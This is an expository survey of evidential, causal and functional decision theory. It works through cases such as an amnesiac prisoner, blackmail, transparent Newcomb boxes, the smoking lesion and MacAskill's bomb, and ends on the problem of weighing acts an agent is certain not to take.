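John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, they show him a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later round also shows red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John sees a red light, doesn't know which round he is in, and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

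Imagine 200 such prisoners, half of them with each result of the coin toss. Their choices affect how many red lights they see:

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share of red lights that follow tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay when they see red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |
| None pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |

For example, if the 100 prisoners whose coin landed tails all pay, 90 see red in the first round. Those 90 see red again, along with 9 of the other 10.

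John's credence that he will be tortured is therefore 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Under EDT he should pay, since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar or two. But half the prisoners are tortured whatever they do. His credence is lower if he pays because paying now is a sign that he also paid in the first round, in which case this light may be red only because he rigged it. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone who gets a warning the day before each migraine. That person shouldn't pay for extra false alarms to make each warning less worrying.

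A craving or a metatickle can't screen off this correlation, because the correlation depends on what John actually chooses in both rounds. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring ratifiability might change the verdict, but they object that such requirements sometimes rule out every option.

Philosophers also disagree about how evidence works after memory loss. On one view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that the two rounds look different. The figures of 86.7% and 90% then hold on all the major views. Readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality can replace the two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

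### Deciding before the letter arrives

An evidentialist can reply that EDT gives the right advice in both cases if the agent consults it before making the observation. Before any letter arrives, the news that the agent would pay is worth −$100.2 million, and the news that it would refuse −$0.6 million. An agent following EDT would therefore spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. Likewise, before John sees a light, his chance of torture is 50% whatever he plans, so he should plan to save his money. On this reply, the mistake is to evaluate the act after the observation instead of evaluating a policy, which fixes in advance what to do after each possible observation.

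Conditioning on a policy can mean more than one thing. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways of applying EDT to an agent that makes a series of choices. Let h be everything it has done and observed so far, a its next act, π its plan for all later acts and e its next observation. One version predicts the observation from the next act alone, and the other also uses the plan:

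Action version: P(e | h & a)

Policy version: P(e | h & a & π)

The action and policy versions lead to different choices in a longer story about kittens and parasites. A man may meet a kitten later, and if he does, he will decide not to pet it, because petting it would be a sign of infection. For a fee, he can first see a doctor, who will test him and remove any parasite. In the action version, he doesn't treat his future restraint as evidence until he meets a kitten, so he sees the doctor. In the policy version, his plan to leave kittens alone already counts as evidence that he is healthy, even if he never meets one, so he doesn't pay to see the doctor.

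For CDT the two versions always agree, because an agent that treats its future acts as interventions learns nothing from its plans.

Both versions of EDT recommend paying the researcher. Both include h, so they take the letter into account once it has arrived, and with only one act left to choose, they are the same rule. Choosing a plan before the letter arrives doesn't help, because Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to carry out when the time came, which rules out a plan to refuse.

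The agent will refuse only if it chooses its policy by the probabilities it had before the letter and keeps to that policy after the letter has changed them. This rule still uses Jeffrey's formula and doesn't need a concept of cause, so it can arguably be called a form of EDT. But it gives up the idea that a rational agent takes the act that would be the best news, given what it now believes. After the letter, refusing is worth −150 million and paying −100 million, yet an agent following the policy rule still refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham, called cohesive decision theory, under which you do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life. They treat it as a rival to EDT because it doesn't recommend acts for being good news.

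Evaluating policies also has a drawback. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor rewards people who would take only one box even after seeing what is in both. Arntzenius (2007) notes in *No Regrets* that followers of EDT and CDT will both take everything they see, and so will find the million missing. People who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find the million. Arntzenius calls these people insane, and ordinary EDT also implies that they choose badly. An evidentialist who evaluates policies has to choose as they do. If the predictor is imperfect, she could end up taking only a box she can see is empty and leaving the $1,000 behind.

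### Paying not to look

A related difficulty for ordinary EDT is that an evidential agent would pay not to see what is in Newcomb's opaque box. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor the agent would pay up to $799,000, because she expects $900,000 if she doesn't look and only $101,000 if she does.

This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which holds that gathering more evidence before a decision is always rational if doing so takes negligible resources. Intuitively, you can always ignore what you learn and do what you would have done anyway. Brian Skyrms and others later studied how the theorem fails under EDT.

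To see why it fails, write I for what she might see, which is a full box or an empty one. Jeffrey's formula gives:

V(A) = Σ P(I | A) · V(A & I), summing over the possible observations

Whichever she sees, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If she gave "full" and "empty" the same weights for both acts, taking both would also be worth $1,000 more before she looked. But under EDT, "full" has a weight of 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Once she looks, she is certain of the contents, so the weights no longer depend on her act and her preference reverses. She can foresee the reversal, but she can't ignore what she sees, since EDT requires her to use it.

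Arntzenius shows that the reversal can happen even when there is nothing left to decide. Mary types into a computer whether to take one box or both. The first box holds $1, and the second holds $10 or nothing. When she types her choice, taking only the second box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Before anyone reads her instruction, she sees what is in the boxes, and she isn't quite sure what she typed. Whatever she sees, she now hopes she typed "both", and she knew all along that she would.

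Arntzenius thinks that if you are rational, you shouldn't be able to foresee that new evidence alone will make you regret your choice. You should follow the advice of a friend who shares your beliefs and desires but has learned something more, and your future self is such a friend. He shows that causal decision theorists satisfy this requirement if they describe the causal possibilities finely enough. They weight the possibilities by unconditional credences, and the value you expect such a credence to have later, on average, is always its current value. This isn't generally true of credences conditional on an act, which evidential decision theorists use.

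The evidentialist can accept all this and still not look, because she knows that her later self will recommend taking both boxes, and she expects people who follow that recommendation to end up with $1,000. Arntzenius argues that CDT leads to regret too, since in Egan's case of the button that kills psychopaths, a causal decision theorist will regret either decision as soon as he makes it. Isaacs and Levinstein are also fairly lenient about paying not to look. By paying, the evidential agent prevents a later choice that she now thinks is bad, whereas the only later choice John has to protect is whether to waste another dollar.

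### Betting on baseball

In Arntzenius's baseball bets, information again seems to harm an evidential agent. The Yankees win 90% of the games. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Once the predictor has told Mary whether she will win her bet, under EDT she always backs the Red Sox, because that bet has the larger win and the smaller loss. Arntzenius's causal decision theorist does better by ignoring the announcement, which gives her no information about the game unless she has some view about how she will bet.

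Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent. Wells, a critic of EDT, explains and accepts the objection. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees to be the better bet, and EDT doesn't tell her to back the Red Sox. After it, EDT does tell her to back the Red Sox, but by then she expects them to be the better bet, whichever announcement she has heard. EDT seems to recommend a foreseeably worse bet only if we combine its advice from after the announcement with Mary's forecast from before it.

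Wells tries to repair the example by letting Mary pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Under EDT she pays and then backs the Yankees. But a causal decision theorist who knows how she makes decisions pays too. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet. Backing the Yankees is better under CDT only if her credence that they will win is above two-thirds. Since her bet is sure to lose, that credence must equal her credence that she will back the Red Sox. So if she expects to back the Yankees, she must expect them to lose, and she should switch. She faces the same instability as the traveller in Death in Damascus and ends up no richer than the evidentialist.

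### Poorer from the same start

Wells thinks riches are evidence of good judgement only when everyone had the same chances, and he denies that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem did. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* similarly has a two-boxer conclude that people show their rationality in how much wealth they create, not in how much they end up with.

In Wells's own case, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must take the box, but you can choose to take it for free or to pay $3,000 for it. Paying is obviously silly. Next, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay and sets a light as follows:

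- If the box contains the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and she expects you to pay, she leaves the light off.
- In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to decide.

You may look at the light before you choose, or you may pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking.

If the predictor is perfect, the news values in dollars are:

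| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Light not seen | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If the light is on and you pay for the box, the predictor must have expected that, so the box can't contain the bill. You are certain to gain $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If you take the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the bill.

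Eva, who follows EDT, can see that if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever the light shows, and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000. Casey, who follows CDT, would never pay for the box, because paying can't change what is in it. Whether or not she looks at the light, she takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. A fair coin determined what was in both their boxes. Wells shows that the result also holds if the predictor is 99% accurate, and concludes that EDT is false.

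One objection is that Eva only needs a way to bind herself. If she could commit to keeping the $2,000 and taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do it, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells accepts that a bad result shouldn't count against a theory if every theory needs binding to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein describe roughly such a case, in which a blackmailer plants a computer virus only after becoming quite sure that the agent will pay $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million. Once the virus is in place, EDT and CDT both recommend paying, though either kind of agent would have been better off committed to refusing. But in his own case, Wells replies, Casey does well by following CDT even though she can't bind herself either.

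The evidentialist can answer that causal agents need commitments in other cases. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent who will face Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. An evidential agent has no use for the contract. A causal agent will sign it if the predictor hasn't yet made a prediction, because the contract will make her take one box and so cause the predictor to put the million in it.

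In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies to Wells that the story could describe four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. The underlying complaint, as Weatherson summarises it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), is that Eva and Casey have different evidence about something that matters to the choice. When they decide whether to pay the fee, Eva believes that she would later pay for the box and Casey believes that she wouldn't. Comparing their winnings therefore doesn't compare how the two theories handle the same decision problem. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this is a serious weakness in Wells's argument.

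Weatherson doubts that the complaint about Wells's case is fair, because it would also undermine the evidentialist's favourite argument, that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Those two groups differ in a similar way, since a person who expects to take both boxes thinks the opaque one is empty, and a person who expects to take one thinks it is full.

Ahmed has a separate argument against explaining those riches by unequal opportunity. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), he considers stories in which someone acts on her own decision, but a hidden device would have forced her to do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers hold that the device deprives her of the opportunity to act differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also excuse two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to make a million.

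Weatherson avoids the dispute about evidence with a game of his own. A fair coin lands, and the player sees the result, but a demon doesn't. The player announces "up" or "down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to be right and has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after each result. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
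|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "up". After tails, the payoff depends on what the demon predicted. If he expected "up" after both results, he learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so "up" is worth an average of 34. If he expected "down" after tails, he can infer from "down" how the coin landed, and the player gets 44. An evidential player therefore announces "down" after tails. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

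Causal decision theorists disagree about this choice, and Weatherson uses Gallow's version. After tails, "up" would beat "down" by 12 if the demon predicted "up", and "down" would beat "up" by only 4 if he predicted "down". Gallow's theory favours the act with the larger possible advantage, so someone who follows it always announces "up". The demon then has to guess at random, and the player averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

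The two players have the same evidence when they choose differently. Each has seen tails and knows that she would have announced "up" after heads. So Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply here, and the evidential player is still much poorer on average.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 in the table were any positive number below 60, the evidential player would end up richer, even though that payoff is available only after heads and the players act differently only after tails. He thinks comparisons of wealth measure which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, but neither theory chooses acts that way. An evidentialist who did, by picking a policy before the coin landed, would also announce "up" every time.

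## What changes when the choice is the output of an algorithm?

If an agent's act is the output of an algorithm, everyone who runs that algorithm on the same inputs does the same thing. In a population where everyone reasons alike, a lesion can't lead some people to smoke and others to refrain, so smoking is no longer a sign of the lesion. A predictor who knows the algorithm can still forecast its output, so taking one box can remain a sign of the million. Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this difference and recommends both smoking and taking one box. Critics reply that nobody has explained how to tell correlations like the predictor's from those like the lesion's.

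### The correlation that disappears

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes a decision algorithm as a process that takes in a problem and a set of observations and outputs an act. Given the same input at another place or time, it gives the same output. This holds even if the best act is to toss a coin, because every copy of the algorithm will decide to toss one, although the coins may land differently.

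EDT is such an algorithm. In the earlier figures for the smoking lesion, 20% of people had the lesion, including 69.2% of smokers and 2.7% of non-smokers. Now suppose that all 1,000 people in the group follow EDT, believe those figures and want the same things. Each of them calculates that refraining is worth about 963,500 and smoking about 312,500, so they all refrain:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
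| Smoke | 0 | 0 |
| Don't smoke | 200 | 800 |

Now that everyone refrains from smoking, the share of non-smokers with the lesion is 20%, not 2.7%, and the 69.2% figure for smokers applies to no one. Everyone refrained because of beliefs that are false about their own group.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT, but they say that their evidential agent's probability distribution "lies to her". Her figures could be accurate only if she did not know her own desires and did not know that the people around her use a different decision procedure from hers. They concede that the case is more unfair to EDT than philosophers generally suppose, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

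If she knows that everyone around her follows EDT, and the lesion has no influence on what such people do, then smoking is no sign of the lesion, and her credence that she has it should stay at 20% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth 795,000 and refraining 794,000, so under EDT she should smoke. The others will smoke too, and her belief that smoking is no sign of the lesion will still be true once they all have.

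In a mixed population, smoking and the lesion are still correlated overall. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people follow EDT and refrain, and the other half behave as in the original case. Then 69.2% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 12.6% of non-smokers. Those figures are right for a person picked at random, but someone who knows that she follows EDT also knows that she belongs to the half in which nobody smokes.

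The correlation could return if people don't always do what they decide. Suppose everyone follows EDT and decides not to smoke, but a craving overpowers 1% of those with the lesion, and 0.1% of those without it smoke by accident. About 71% of the smokers then have the lesion. But none of them chose to smoke, so an evidentialist can doubt that their cases are much evidence about people who smoke on purpose.

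The lesion could also affect the inputs to the algorithm, for example by making people enjoy smoking more. Followers of the same theory might then act differently, but anyone who knew what she enjoyed could use the tickle defence. Or the lesion could affect which algorithm people run, as in Neal's story. Then people no longer all reason alike, and the correlation can be real.

### Choosing a theory for everyone

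Sjölander uses his causal model of the smoking case, with its separate variables for an agent's decision theory and her beliefs, to ask which theory does best. He imagines a policy-maker who can set everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average utility. He writes this average as E(U(d)), where d is the theory the policy-maker chooses. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if two conditions hold:

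- People have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to consider.
- The theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

Followers of EDT who have correct beliefs about the same population all choose the same act. Followers of CDT also all choose the same act, and it is the one that gives the highest average utility when everyone does it. So the average under CDT can't be lower than under EDT. In the smoking case, the average is 795,000 under CDT and 794,000 under EDT.

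The first condition is questionable because the beliefs it counts as correct for a follower of EDT concern the correlation in the population before the policy-maker stepped in, when people chose in various ways. Once everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, and those beliefs are out of date. Sjölander admits that the condition has a "touch of circularity", since people act on the correlation and the correlation depends on how they act. He answers that the beliefs come first and the facts may turn out to match them. In the lesion case they don't match, so an evidentialist can say that EDT loses only because its followers rely on statistics about other people.

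The measure is causal because the policy-maker intervenes on people's decision theory. If we instead compared people who already follow CDT with people who already follow EDT, a lesion that made people adopt CDT would make the CDT group look unhealthy. Sjölander doesn't claim his measure is the only reasonable one, and says the choice of measure depends on one's perspective.

A theory also scores higher on this measure if it suits individuals. Suppose 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking, and that a person's utility is 1 if she does what is better for her and 0 otherwise. As Sjölander defines CDT, its followers base their choice on the population average, so they all smoke and their average utility is 0.7. He proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each person does what she expects to be best for her. If everyone's beliefs are correct, the average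 is 1. Many causal decision theorists would say that this is what they already meant by CDT, and Sjölander suspects that some of them did.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's theory may affect her winnings without going through her act, because the predictor may respond to it. Let x be the visible prize and z the hidden one. The average winnings under theory d are:

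E(U(d)) = x · P(agent takes both boxes under d) + z · P(predictor expects one box under d)

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, and under EDT everyone takes only the opaque box if the predictor is accurate enough. Suppose a policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT, and let Δ be the resulting increase in the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes. Each person gains x, the amount in the transparent box, but loses Δz on average, where z is the prize that the opaque box may contain. Sjölander concludes that CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000.

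Under EDT, the threshold for taking one box is also 0.001, but it applies to a correlation. The probability that the predictor expects two boxes must be more than 0.001 higher for people who take two than for people who take one. That difference can be large even when Δ is zero. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education might be 90% accurate about people as they are now, but a course in decision theory wouldn't change any of those traits. If everyone took the course and switched to CDT, her predictions would stay the same and each person would gain $1,000. A predictor who studies eye movements or brain activity might notice the switch. If she expects two boxes from 10% of people under EDT and 90% under CDT, people average $900,000 under EDT and $101,000 under CDT.

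A theory that tells people to randomise can beat both. The ideal probability of taking both boxes is the point at which raising it slightly would raise the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by x/z times as much. For example, Neal's predictor goes by the majority of three simulations. If each simulation independently takes both boxes with probability p, at least two do so with probability 3p² − 2p³. The best p is about 1 in 6,000, which gives the eight-cent gain that Neal found.

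### Choosing the output of a function

A policy-maker can treat the forecast as a result of the theory people follow. Under functional decision theory (FDT), each agent treats her own choice in a similar way. She compares what would happen if her decision function gave one output or another, wherever anyone computes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because the first would still be pink if the second's owner had bought a green calculator instead. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a calculator had shown a different number, someone copying down its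 answer would have written that number instead.

A predictor who models the agent's reasoning is like the other calculator, so when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she should also imagine that the predictor expected it and left the opaque box empty. The lesion isn't a model of anybody's reasoning, so when she imagines smoking, her chance of having the lesion stays the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causal decision theorist treats the two cases differently. A causal agent would sign a contract to take one box if the predictor hadn't yet made the forecast, but wouldn't sign a contract to give up smoking, however early someone offered it. The causal theorist can reply that once the agent faces the boxes, it is too late to influence the forecast.

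The three theories maximise these quantities, where x is now what the agent has observed:

EDT: E[V | Act = a, Obs = x]

CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

In the formula for FDT, P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical as well as causal dependence. The agent intervenes on the output of her function instead of on her physical act. With a 99% accurate predictor and the earlier figures for smoking, the advantages come out as follows:

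| | One box over two | Smoking over refraining |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | +979,000 | −651,000 |
| CDT | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| FDT | +979,000 | +1,000 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's own, more complicated model of the smoking case, the lesion gives people a taste for smoking, and the agent doesn't know whether she has that taste. So she doesn't know which of two functions controls her body, the one that values smoking at 1,000 or the one that values it at −1. If 20% of people have the lesion, smoking is better by only 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that it is contrived to suppose that people don't know what they want.

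FDT's formula also treats observations differently. The agent doesn't condition on her observation x, but uses it only to identify which output she is choosing. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a ride to the city for $1,000, which she must pay when they arrive. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the passenger is safe, paying does her no good, so under EDT and CDT she should keep her money. If she knows she will do this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Under FDT she should pay, because the driver is likely to rescue her only if her algorithm's output is "pay".

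The advice under FDT is similar in the earlier case of the transparent boxes. If a predictor forecasts with 99% accuracy what an agent would do on seeing both boxes full, an agent who would leave the $1,000 expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, since she can still take the $1,000 if the other box is empty. An agent who always takes both expects $11,000. So under FDT the agent should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

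### Putting the decision rule in the graph

FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways, in what it counts as dependence and in how it treats observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by adding variables to the usual causal graph. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a partner that represents the mechanism behind it. The partner of the agent's decision, D, is her decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from R to D, and a chain of arrows runs from R through the predictor's method to her forecast. The decision and the forecast together determine the payoff, U. EDT still conditions on D and CDT still intervenes on it, but FDT now maximises:

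E[U | do(R = r)]

Conditioning on her decision D gives the agent information about R, and so about the forecast. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from R to D, so D no longer gives her information about the forecast. Intervening on R changes both D and the forecast.

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed. An evidential, causal or functional theory can be updateless or not, which gives six theories:

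| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ in the twin case, where two programs have the same source code. Updateless CDT uses a physical interpretation of an intervention on one program's rule, in which the code compiles differently only on that machine and the twin stays the same. FDT uses a logical interpretation, in which the code compiles differently everywhere, so the twin changes too.

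The graph also shows how to avoid a contradiction in the case of the transparent boxes. Someone could decide to take both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she sees that it is missing. Any forecast of her act that determined what was in the box would then be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on her rule, so that the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw particular contents in the box.

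An agent that chooses its policy before a blackmail letter arrives, and keeps to it afterwards, is following updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems whose coherence is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. It also requires less knowledge. One can learn what EDT needs by watching what happens to similar agents. One could in principle learn what CDT needs by assigning acts to agents at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee. Nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal the logical dependence that FDT needs.

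But updateless EDT still treats signs as reasons. If a lesion affected which rule people followed, as Neal's does, following a rule that permits smoking would be a sign of cancer, and updateless EDT would recommend a different rule. FDT was meant to avoid this kind of recommendation.

### Which correlations count?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They assume that the agent already has a correct graph. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that they ask the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, namely that a fixed function has a different output, without explaining how to suppose it. He wonders why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent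 who chooses the act in question.

He also asks how much else she should change when she imagines FDT recommending a different act. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a quite different problem. If she can't assume that the second recommendation stays the same, she might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other one.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor could know nothing about your algorithm and go by your nationality, perhaps because Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. That correlation seems merely statistical, so under FDT you should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are like this, which would mean that FDT usually implies two-boxing. The researcher Abram Demski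 suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that they would then lose much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Sjölander's result gives them a reason to accept it anyway. Teaching a Scottish person CDT doesn't make her English, so Δ is zero and everyone would be richer if they took both boxes. This won't satisfy someone who wants to take one box because one-boxers are richer on average, but that person should probably defend EDT.

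MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose some physical process makes people take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. Under FDT they should take both boxes. If an onlooker instead notices the process in each person and puts the money in by hand, it is unclear whether the onlooker has made a forecast that depends on the person's decision function. We could also make the process gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point FDT's advice would change, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

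A defender can answer that subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens it without eliminating it. The value of taking one box would then rise gradually, and the advice would change at the point where the two options were equally good. EDT's advice also changes suddenly when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and nobody seems to count that against EDT. But this answer requires a way to measure the degree of dependence, which FDT doesn't have.

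There may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't and omits it whenever ours would. The calculator is computing something different if the sign means the same there as here, but the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning there. He thinks there is only a physical process and our interpretation of it, so whether a predictor runs your algorithm is also a matter of interpretation. Demski replies that other theories have these difficulties too when the agent is a computer program, and that FDT is at least an attempt to deal with them. He prefers to defend updateless decision theory, which he says is well defined for one-player games without any account of logical dependence.

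### A bomb in the box

MacAskill also argues that FDT gives terrible advice in cases where its recommendation is clear. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice won't affect how anyone treats you later.

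Under EDT and CDT, you should pay the $100, but under FDT you should take the bomb. If your function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb. That output therefore saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death, which is worth it unless such a death is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, you should choose the act with the best outcome when you are certain what each act will bring.

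Demski answers that the story describes more than one possible outcome, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across all of them, weighted by their original probabilities. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that what the simulation saw also matters. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box. A real person who sees a bomb then knows the predictor has made a mistake, and can take the right box without changing what the simulation did. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

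MacAskill worries that judging acts by your original probabilities means ignoring evidence in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus. His worry is that you would still have to order avocado. Demski replies that you wouldn't, because the best policy from the start was to order whichever you turned out to like. An updateless agent can respond to evidence, and usually does what an updating agent would do. The two agents act differently when something else depends on the policy, such as whether there is a bomb in the box.

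In an example from Schwarz, you can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is very good at picking people who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In their version, the victim can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900 and being willing to pay costs $1,000. So the victim should refuse even if she has been wrongly targeted. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she should pay. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

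### Better off by what measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that people who follow it tend to get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do better. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if we also count how seldom they get such letters. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but thinks a theory of choice should be judged by what it recommends once the agent is in a given situation.

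Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do worse even by the engineer's standard. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So following FDT means having children and being miserable, whereas following CDT lets him remain childless and happy. A commenter objected that the father would have needed the same reason to have children, as would the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and so had no children. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably chose the same way, so nothing in the story is impossible. An FDT defender could still say that families who follow FDT are more likely to continue, but their members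 don't seem to lead better lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. They say it is no argument against FDT that its followers do poorly when someone rewards people simply for following CDT. They admit that fairness is hard to define. A game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would responds only to behaviour, but FDT agents always lose it. Schwarz adds that each side can define "depends" to suit itself. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is already in the box.

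Sjölander applies a precise version of the idea to Newcomb's problem. He assumes that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts, so the predictor responds to what people do and not to why they do it. This doesn't settle the dispute, because his measure already counts the forecast as a result of the theory people follow, while a causal decision theorist standing in front of the boxes can't change the forecast by changing her theory.

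MacAskill thinks we can use CDT to judge both acts and what kind of person to be. Confessing may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, while being someone who cooperates has better effects over a lifetime. Schwarz suggests changing what agents want. If each prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, she will want to minimize the total years they serve. With the sentences given earlier, staying silent reduces that total from 8 years to 2 if her twin is silent, and from 10 to 8 if her twin confesses, so a causal decision theorist who cares in this way will stay silent. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. MacDermott and colleagues expect artificial agents to face them more often, because others can copy or inspect their code.

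## How can an agent weigh an act it knows it will not take?

An agent who is certain that she won't take an act can't use Jeffrey's formula to weigh it, because the formula uses probabilities conditional on the act, and these are undefined when the act has probability zero. If she has a small chance of taking the act by accident, the probabilities are defined, but they may reflect what the accident indicates rather than what a deliberate choice would. The problem is worst for a program that knows its own code, since it may work out what it will do before it has compared its options. The proposed remedies work in simple cases, but none works in every case.

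### Dividing by zero

To get a probability conditional on an act, one divides by the probability of the act. If the act has probability zero, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose Eve, who follows EDT, can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and she is certain that she will take the $1. She then cannot calculate the news value of taking the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give this example, define EDT so that an agent ignores any act with probability zero. That leaves Eve with only one option, so she takes the $1.

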